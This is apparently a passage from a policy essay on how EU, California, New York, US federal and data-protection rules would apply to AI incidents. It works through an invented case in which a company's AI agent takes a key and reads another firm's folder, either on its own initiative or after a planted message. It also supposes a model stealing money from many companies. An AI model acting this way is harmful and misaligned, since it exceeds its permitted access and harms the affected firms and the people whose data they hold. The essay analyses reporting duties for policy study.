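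The AI Act can be read more broadly, since it covers incidents that a system leads to "directly or indirectly". The Commission could therefore, without changing the law, tell makers to report their part in a joint failure. It would also have to say who reports first, or each company would wait for the others.

SB 53 also handles accumulated harm badly, because a single incident has to cause the $1 billion in damage. Suppose one model steals $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in separate thefts. The thefts total $2 billion, but none comes near the threshold. A rule that added up incidents with the same cause would cover these thefts, provided somebody had recognised that the cause was the same.

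### Alder's event under these laws

Nobody in the invented case would have to report it to California or New York. Birch, Alder and Cedar each run an agent, but none of them has trained a frontier model. The company that developed Birch's model may be a frontier developer, but the agent's reading of one folder didn't injure anyone or cause $1 billion in damage.

The engineer could use California's portal as a member of the public, but she couldn't answer its question about why the event is a critical safety incident, because it isn't one. Her agent isn't entitled to report, though she could paste its account into the form under her own name. The office could leave her report unread.

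In the EU, Article 73 wouldn't apply even after its new start date, because file transfer is not a high-risk use. Under the Code of Practice, the model's developer would have five days to report the break-in if it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, but a break-in to one folder probably doesn't. The developer would also have to know about it. If Birch runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer would find out only if Birch or Alder told it.

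The federal practices fit best, because although they are mainly for companies that train and test advanced agents, they may also apply to companies that use them. If Birch's agent took the key on its own initiative, this was probably a control incident, and Birch should notify Cedar, send it a timeline and consider telling NIST. If a planted message or Birch's managers told the agent to take the key, the event falls outside the definition of a control incident. Alder's engineer can't tell which of these happened, so she shouldn't wait for the event to be classified before calling Cedar.

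The strictest deadline may come from data protection law rather than an AI law. If the folder contained personal data about people in the EU, Cedar would normally have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the access. Cedar, the victim, would then have a legal duty to report, while Birch, whose agent read the files, might have none under the AI laws.
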